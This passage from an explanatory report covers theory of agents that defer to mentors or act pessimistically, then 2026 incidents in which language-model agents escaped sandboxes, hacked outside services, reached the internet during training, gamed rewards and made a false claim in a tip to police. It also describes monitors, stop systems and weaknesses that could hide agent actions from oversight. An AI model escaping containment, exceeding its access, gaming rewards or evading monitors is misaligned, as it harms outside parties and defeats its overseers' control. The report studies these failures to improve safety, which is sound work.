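When the recalibration used questions from the test itself, the outside threshold clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%, but its advantage at 75% was uncertain. Moon then recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, whose subjects range from popular to obscure. There, the outside threshold did worse than the "I abstain" line at 75%. The confidence estimates did not transfer well to the new questions, although both sets contain short factual questions in a similar format.

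Some of the miscalibration may come from how developers train their models. Moon measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions as the average probability a model gave its chosen answer minus the share of questions it got right. Overconfidence was about nine percentage points higher after training on human or automated preferences than at the stage before. The comparison covers only four related training recipes, and the transfer test only one pair of question sets, so results could differ for larger models or other kinds of question.

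## Agents that defer to a mentor: what has been proved

The CoinRun agents could ask for help, but they often asked too late. Theorists have studied what an agent can guarantee if it recognises unfamiliar situations and has someone reliable to ask. Most of their proofs concern idealised agents, but they help explain why an agent in a dangerous world needs a mentor.

### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

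An asymptotically optimal agent eventually acts as well as any agent could from the situation it is in. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents with this guarantee in every computable environment, roughly any world that a computer program could simulate. The guarantee seems weak because past mistakes don't count against the agent. A robot that has broken itself by falling down the stairs is still optimal if nothing it could do now would earn more reward.

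Cohen and colleagues prove that even this guarantee is dangerous. They assume "No Heaven", meaning that in the real environment no course of action earns close to the maximum reward forever. Suppose a warehouse robot keeps returning to the top of the stairs, where it has tried a fast turn ten times. The argument has four steps:

1. Some computable environment matches everything the robot has seen so far, but pays the maximum reward forever after an eleventh fast turn.
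2. A robot that never made the eleventh turn would earn less than the maximum there, so it would not be optimal in that environment.
3. The guarantee covers every computable environment, so the robot has to make the eleventh turn. The same argument then applies to the twelfth and to every later one.
4. If each turn has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, it survives 100 turns with a probability of at most 37%, and 1,000 turns with a probability of about 0.004%. In the long run, the probability falls to zero.

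The robot avoids destroying itself only if the opportunity disappears, for example because someone walls off the stairs. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, and they prove that an asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. A slightly weaker result holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

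One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, but he never tried, so he never learned what he might be missing.

An agent that maximises its expected reward can decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. Trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, so the agent explores. If the second action still gives 0 at step 100, the agent thinks it has only a 1 in 103 chance of ever yielding a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. Stopping can keep an agent out of danger, but it can also leave it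 with a poor policy.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, while the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulation with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents.

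### Chances of survival that multiply

Mentee needs a probability for every computable environment, which no real computer could calculate. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids this by studying a simpler problem. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before.

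The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs. As with the warehouse robot, a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds gives an overall chance of about 0.37. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's, so if the mentor is always safe, the agent's regret here is about 0.63.

Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per round approach zero, which still allows catastrophes to accumulate. An agent might reduce its average risk from 1 in 100 over 10,000 rounds to 1 in 1,000 over a million rounds, but its expected number of catastrophes would rise from 100 to 1,000 if it could continue after each one. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

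The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality it would see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely one was. It learns by seeing what the mentor does. To use this advice elsewhere, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

loss of safety from using the mentor's action for another input ≤ L × distance between the inputs

If L is 0.1 and two inputs are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

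### When asking for help isn't enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm works in general, even with this assumption. If the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

A simplified version of the construction uses random inputs from the range 0 to 1, which is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk. Knowing which action is safe in one section gives no information about the other sections.

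Suppose the agent asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong, so it takes about 450,000 risky actions. With L = 1, local generalisation allows these actions an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each. The agent's chance of surviving them all is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000. If the agent asked more often, an adversary could divide the inputs into more sections, as long as the share of rounds in which the agent asks still shrank.

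The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that an agent could learn in a setting without danger. Suppose the mentor follows one of 1,000 known policies, and the agent finds out the mentor's action after every prediction. If the agent always predicts what most of the remaining policies would do, each mistake rules out at least half of them, so it can make at most nine mistakes. Plaut and colleagues also cover many infinite classes, though for some they have to assume that the inputs aren't concentrated too heavily on a few cases.

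The algorithm uses a standard method called Hedge, which gives each candidate policy a weight, lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor, and proposes an action. The agent then checks whether it has seen the mentor take that action for a similar input. If it hasn't, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then so that Hedge can keep learning.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm each mistake can do. For example, 50 mistakes with a risk of at most 0.0001 each add no more than 0.005 to the total risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question approach zero.

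### What "similar" has to mean

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues illustrate similarity with spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry about the same risk of cancer, so a doctor's decision about one should suit the other. But if the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, the agent would have to treat two almost identical-looking spots as very different. Two situations are similar in the required sense only if the mentor's action in one is also safe in the other.

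The proof assumes that the agent can perfectly measure the distance to the nearest relevant example, though the agent doesn't need to know L or the features that make situations similar. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The detectors in the CoinRun tests were far from perfect.

An assumption like local generalisation is necessary. Without it, a single disagreement with the mentor could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that avoiding catastrophe can then be impossible even when the policy class is learnable.

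### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

An agent with a job to do has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent gets only one try, and without further information it can't tell which action is which, but it can ask a mentor if it has one.

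The 2025 paper extends the earlier result to environments like this, where the agent's actions change its later situations and nobody resets it. Regret now compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1, although the same agent would count as successful under asymptotic optimality.

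The proof treats any departure from the mentor's likely course as a possible catastrophe. If the agent's total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R, its lost reward over T steps is at most (T + 1)R, because a departure can, at worst, spoil every remaining step. The average loss per step therefore approaches zero whenever R does. With a million steps and R = 0.001, the agent loses at most about 1,000 units of reward out of a possible million.

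Progress towards self-sufficiency can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe a situation, the upper bound on the share of steps in which the agent asks its mentor for help shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. With ten numbers, and ignoring constant factors, the bound is 53% for the first million steps and falls to 10% only after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could improve it considerably, but they state that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

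### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) returns to agents that consider a very broad range of possible worlds. The agent gives each world-model a probability and updates these probabilities from experience. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then picks the plan with the best worst case across the models it kept.

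The table shows an invented example with rewards between 0 and 1.

| World-model | Probability | Value of familiar plan | Value of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3% | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.85, the agent considers models 1 and 2 and chooses the new plan. At β = 0.95, it also considers model 3, under which the new plan is worth only 0.1, so it chooses the familiar one. At β = 0.98, it adds model 4, and both plans have a worst-case value of 0, so the agent defers to its mentor, as it always does when the highest worst-case value is 0.

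Otherwise, the decision to hand over is partly random. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It subtracts its own worst-case reward from this figure, then draws a random number, for instance between 0 and 2, and hands over if the difference is larger than that number. If the mentor would earn 0.9 and the agent's own worst case is 0.5, the difference is 0.4 and the chance of a handover is 20%.

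Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of a handover approaches zero. Their safety theorem states that, for any event that has never happened before and is within a chosen limit on computational complexity, a high enough β ensures, with probability as close to 1 as the designers like, that the agent will not cause the event unless the mentor has caused it first.

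The designers need only an upper limit on how hard the event is to recognise, and then a high enough β. They don't have to define the event itself. In an Alignment Forum post with the paper's title, michaelcohen (2020) gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of such an event.

The post also explains how pessimism could prevent an agent from taking control of its own reward. Suppose the agent has two possible explanations for its reward, either that its operators are satisfied or that someone pressed certain keys on a computer. If it considered only the keys, it might seize the computer. A pessimistic agent also considers that seizing the computer would earn little if reward depends on the operators' satisfaction. It does better in the worst case by satisfying the operators, who then press the keys.

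### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of −L is also possible. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose.

Suppose L is 100 and the agent is assured of 0.9. A new scheme promises 1, but leads to −100 with probability p. Its expected value is

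(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p

This is below 0.9 when p is greater than 0.1/101, so the agent refuses the scheme if it sees more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The table shows how this limit depends on L and on the reward the agent already expects.

| Assured reward | Limit if disaster pays 0 | Limit at L = 100 | Limit at L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
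| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.005% |

An agent used to poor rewards accepts more risk, so its designers need to keep the real rewards near the top of the range it believes possible.

The agent hands over to a mentor in two cases:

- If even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action. With L = 100 and a reward of 1 otherwise, this happens when the chance of permanent disaster reaches about 2%.
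- At random times, a mentor takes over for a longer stretch so that the agent can learn from it. These stretches become rarer but longer.

Agents can still defer often even as deferral becomes rarer. In the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, a stretch of mentor control starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the mentor would be in control about 70% of the time around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

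The first theorem limits how often the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, this happens in at most about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, which is 1% of a million steps and 0.1% of a billion. The comparison always starts from the agent's current situation, so earlier disasters don't count against the agent, as with asymptotic optimality. Ruling out those disasters requires a separate safety theorem.

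For the safety theorem, let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise an event from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for a fixed constant C, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the description doubles the L that the guarantee requires.

The proof uses a construction like the one in the argument against KL penalties. It takes a world-model that fits the past and adds a rule that the reward becomes −L forever once the event happens. Past data can't rule out the new model. Suppose the agent gives this model a probability of 0.001 when the event occurs. With L = 100, the expected value drops from 1 to about 0.9, which isn't enough to trigger a handover. With L = 10,000, it drops to about −9, so a mentor takes over. The agent also foresees this drop, so it won't choose an action that causes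 the event while a better one is available.

The agent may need more than one precedent before it can cause an occurrence itself. Under the theorem, it can cause the nth occurrence only if n(log₂(n + 1))² is greater than L/2^(K + C). If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the mentors have to cause the first 36 occurrences.

The result also covers some harms that no designer has thought of. If the mentors are short programs, "an action that no mentor would ever take" is also a simple event, so with a large enough L, the agent never takes such an action.

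### The price of pessimism

Neither ideal agent can run on a real computer. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates theirs, but Ebtekar and Cohen say a related computable version is still very slow. They hope that neural networks, which may favour simple explanations in a similar way, could replace the ideal calculation. In his Oxford thesis, Cohen (2023) presents pessimism as a viable path to safe agents if the agents can measure their epistemic uncertainty well.

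A forum post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, outlines a way developers could train a pessimistic agent. An adversary learns a world-model that gives the agent the lowest rewards possible while still fitting the recorded data almost as well as the best model does. The agent then practises in that world, where it can try new kinds of lies and be punished for them, even if no human would have caught them. The post reports no experiments, and the method depends on the adversary finding the relevant dangers.

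All these guarantees also depend on how careful the mentor is, because an agent that only matches a careless mentor is careless too. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to build the system. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their mentors need to know only one safe action, whereas the overseer in the Atari experiments had to recognise every dangerous one. But a mentor may have to take over in a situation that the agent or another mentor has created, where normally safe actions may not be safe.

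A harm can also fall outside the definition of an unprecedented event. For example, if a mentor has sent one misleading email, another may count as precedented. Recognising "serious harm to someone's interests" might take a very long program, which could require an impractically high L or β. For delayed harm, Cohen notes in a post that "an action that eventually causes the event" is itself an event, but it may be more complex than the original and so need a higher β.

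Raising the level of pessimism to cover more harms makes the agent less useful. Cohen acknowledges in the post that he doesn't know how useful his agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. Rohin Shah adds in a comment that the agent may end up always deferring to the mentor. The theorem that handovers become rare doesn't settle this, because it puts no limit on how long that takes.

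Ebtekar and Cohen do limit the expected number of safety handovers, to

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives the true environment. With L = 100, γ = 0.99 and an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 7 million steps. But to cover an event with a 100-bit description, L has to be at least 2¹⁰⁰ even if C is zero, and the limit rises to about 10³⁵ steps. The agent might need far fewer handovers in practice, but the two theorems don't show that one setting of L can make it both safe and useful within a realistic time.

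*Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests some ways to make a pessimistic agent less timid. Developers can add training data showing that ordinary actions are fine, so the adversary can no longer predict that they are harmful. They can also make the agent pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is lying. But they must then know which questions matter, and they lose some of the protection against unknown dangers. The post argues that if pessimism still makes an agent too timid, this is at least a "graceful failure".

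The agent may also reject new actions that would be beneficial. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the safety rule can block good outcomes along with bad ones if achieving them requires more skill than any mentor has. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that those mentors are safe.

They also leave open what happens if the agent builds a successor without the same constraints. A mentor could still take over from the original agent and shut it down, but might be unable to stop the successor.

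## Training language-model agents in 2026: limits and pauses

An ideal pessimistic agent hands control to a mentor before it does something unprecedented. No language model is guaranteed to do this, so developers let their models explore inside a closed training environment and stop the run if something goes wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their environments were less closed than they had believed. Both companies paused parts of their work and set new limits on training.

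### Exploration with real tools

A language-model agent uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. In training, it repeatedly attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and its reward for each attempt is a grader's score. Neither the model nor its developers can reliably predict what an untried command will do, so the agent is exploring in the same sense as the warehouse robot.

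Developers try to keep the results of an agent's actions harmless by running it in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. A sandbox serves the same purpose as a robot simulator. But unlike an error in a simulated staircase, which can't injure anyone, a programming error in a sandbox can connect the model to other people's computers.

Several times in 2026, AI models reached systems outside their test or training environments. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In September, an OpenAI research model reached the internet during training.

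Exploration can also teach a model harmful habits if its tasks reward cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn a high score. In later simulations, the model tried to leave its sandbox and attacked other companies' simulated systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did nothing as severe. Over-optimising a faulty reward model has a similar cause, but this model could act on what it had learned. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can produce such behaviour, but Anthropic's view that they contributed to the real incidents is still a hypothesis.

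### What OpenAI paused

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then checked each job before letting it resume. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller runs continued, partly to collect evidence about how the models behaved.

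OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed it 11 days later, on 1 October. During the pause, Business Day reported that the company would resume only once confident in its additional safeguards and expected to need further pauses. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

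### How far a model gets before it stops

A warehouse robot driving at 2 metres per second needed 2 metres to brake. In a training run, the equivalent of braking distance is the number of actions the model can take between the first sign of trouble and the moment the run stops.

Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were to receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a concern. If the alert was about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent that takes one action every five seconds could take another 720 actions if both periods were used in full. OpenAI left the pause to the teams on duty, although Fortune described it as automatic.

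By November, OpenAI had a faster system called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Before a model produces a response, the software that runs it requests permission from Control Room, which denies the request if someone has stopped the job. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly, and the agent in the example could take seven more actions in that time. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

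Another model monitors every frontier training run and can now order a stop without waiting for staff. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until it works again. When The Insider reported on the system, this rule already covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

Anthropic's live classifier acts even earlier, before an action runs. When it detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It filters single actions, like the checks in Google's cooling plants. Anthropic uses a modified version in training so that the model has no incentive to evade the classifier. If the model lost reward whenever it was caught, it could learn to hide its attempts instead of giving them up.

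### Noticing that something has gone wrong

Stopping tests quickly helps only if someone notices the problem. The test runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, but the earliest incidents it had found by then dated from April, three months before. In August it found another from January, seven months before, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed.

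OpenAI had a similar problem and acknowledges in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The monitor did better in September, and OpenAI credits it with detecting the model's contact with the outside, according to The Insider.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, as it reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A simple scan picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. The review turned up the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

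In October the company disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that a Claude model sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified the agencies and restricted some kinds of internet access for models in testing.

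Anthropic also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. The live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but one that reads Claude's reasoning afterwards missed the worst incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that Claude was in a simulation. The test's instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access, which may have encouraged that reasoning. This mistake may therefore have weakened both Claude's own caution and the monitor.

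When developers rely on several layers of protection, it matters a great deal whether the layers' failures are connected. Suppose a sandbox fails in 1 run out of 100 and a monitor misses 1 harmful action in 100. Both failures happen in 1 run out of 10,000 if they are independent, but in 1 run out of 200 if the monitor misses half the harmful actions in runs where the sandbox has failed.

### What the limits measure and what they cost

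In Safety Gym, the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The companies' limits restrict what a model can reach, how long a warning can go unanswered and which tasks a model can train on, but they don't cap the total amount of harm.

| Limit | Who measures it | What triggers a stop | Time to stop | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert rule from August | Automated monitors, then staff | A suspected breach that staff can't rule out | Up to an hour after detection | About 20% extra computing for monitoring |
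| OpenAI's training without live internet | A monitoring model and staff | A problem found by either | Up to 35 seconds after the decision | 11-day pause to strengthen the barriers |
| Anthropic's live classifier | The classifier | An attempt to leave the sandbox | Before the action runs | Several weeks' pause in higher-risk training |
| Anthropic's review of training environments | Automated reviewers and staff | A task that rewards cheating or doesn't work | Removed until fixed | About a month without changes to environments |

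OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their output. If they use 1,000 hours of processor time, monitoring adds about 200. The figure varies a lot between jobs. OpenAI also writes of "great cost and delays" to its research but doesn't give a sum.

Anthropic began reviewing its training environments before the summer's incidents. Its developers were producing new environments faster than the company could check them, so in April it froze all changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as rewards for cheating, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. During the review, staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic paused higher-risk environments again in the summer. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for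 a manual check.

In the spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. In February, after a model began to game its rewards, the company had discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy to undo what the model had learned. Restarting cannot reverse changes that a model has made to someone else's computer.

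### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace the idea to safety-critical industries in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied it to the development of AI systems, including their training, and to their release.

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

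A safety case might claim that a model in training can't reach the internet, and support this with the results of attempted break-outs. During the pause, OpenAI collected such evidence by having teams of its strongest models attack the training environment. The environment was still connected to some services for purposes such as logging, and the models found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them. OpenAI says the models found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and made such attacks part of the safety cases used to decide whether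 frontier training can proceed.

These attacks are good evidence about models as capable as the attackers, but weaker evidence about a training run meant to produce a more capable model, because that model might find a route the attackers missed.

By November, OpenAI required an approved safety justification for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release.

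### Outside checks

Most of the figures above come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's safety reviews can go to an internal advisory group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but neither is an outside body.

METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate the safety of AI systems, examined OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot review. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the fixes by 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

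Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks, give it access to other transcripts, and allow employees to share confidential information. The investigation covers past incidents and doesn't certify that new training runs are safe. A fifth case came to light because the UK's AI Security Institute was running its own tests of a Claude model. In October the US government began requiring AI companies to deal with security incidents involving their models and notify affected parties, which should at least make such incidents harder to conceal.

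### Should the limits be stricter?

Some leaders of AI companies are among those calling for stricter limits. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers assess the risks before every new training run and before using a model internally (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). He wants independent audits and assessors with the same access as employees, and argues that only a law can make every company comply. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers have reliable ways to control them.

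Anthropic's tests support the case for caution. In a simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the worst incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour, but its testing before release had not revealed a risk of misconduct as serious as Mythos 5's.

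The main evidence that present measures are enough comes from OpenAI. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release it, and that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. In a test modelled on that incident, an earlier model without those safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is good evidence of progress on one kind of failure, but it concerns a finished model, and 19 days later a research model escaped during training.

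Anthropic similarly believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is probably true, but a safety margin has to allow for mistakes in the set-up.

Others object to the burden on developers. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It dropped the promise in February, arguing against one developer pausing alone, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares, it warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*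 reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that physically separating data centres from the internet would be worth it, because research teams would have to work on site.

Anthropic has since accepted some of these drawbacks without waiting for an incident. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research runs continue during the delay, which Anthropic will extend if it isn't satisfied by January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

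Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that companies need enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than a delay of fixed length. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes her and adds that nothing guarantees the companies will give themselves that time. Such a standard also has to specify what evidence would meet it. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training off the internet until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be.
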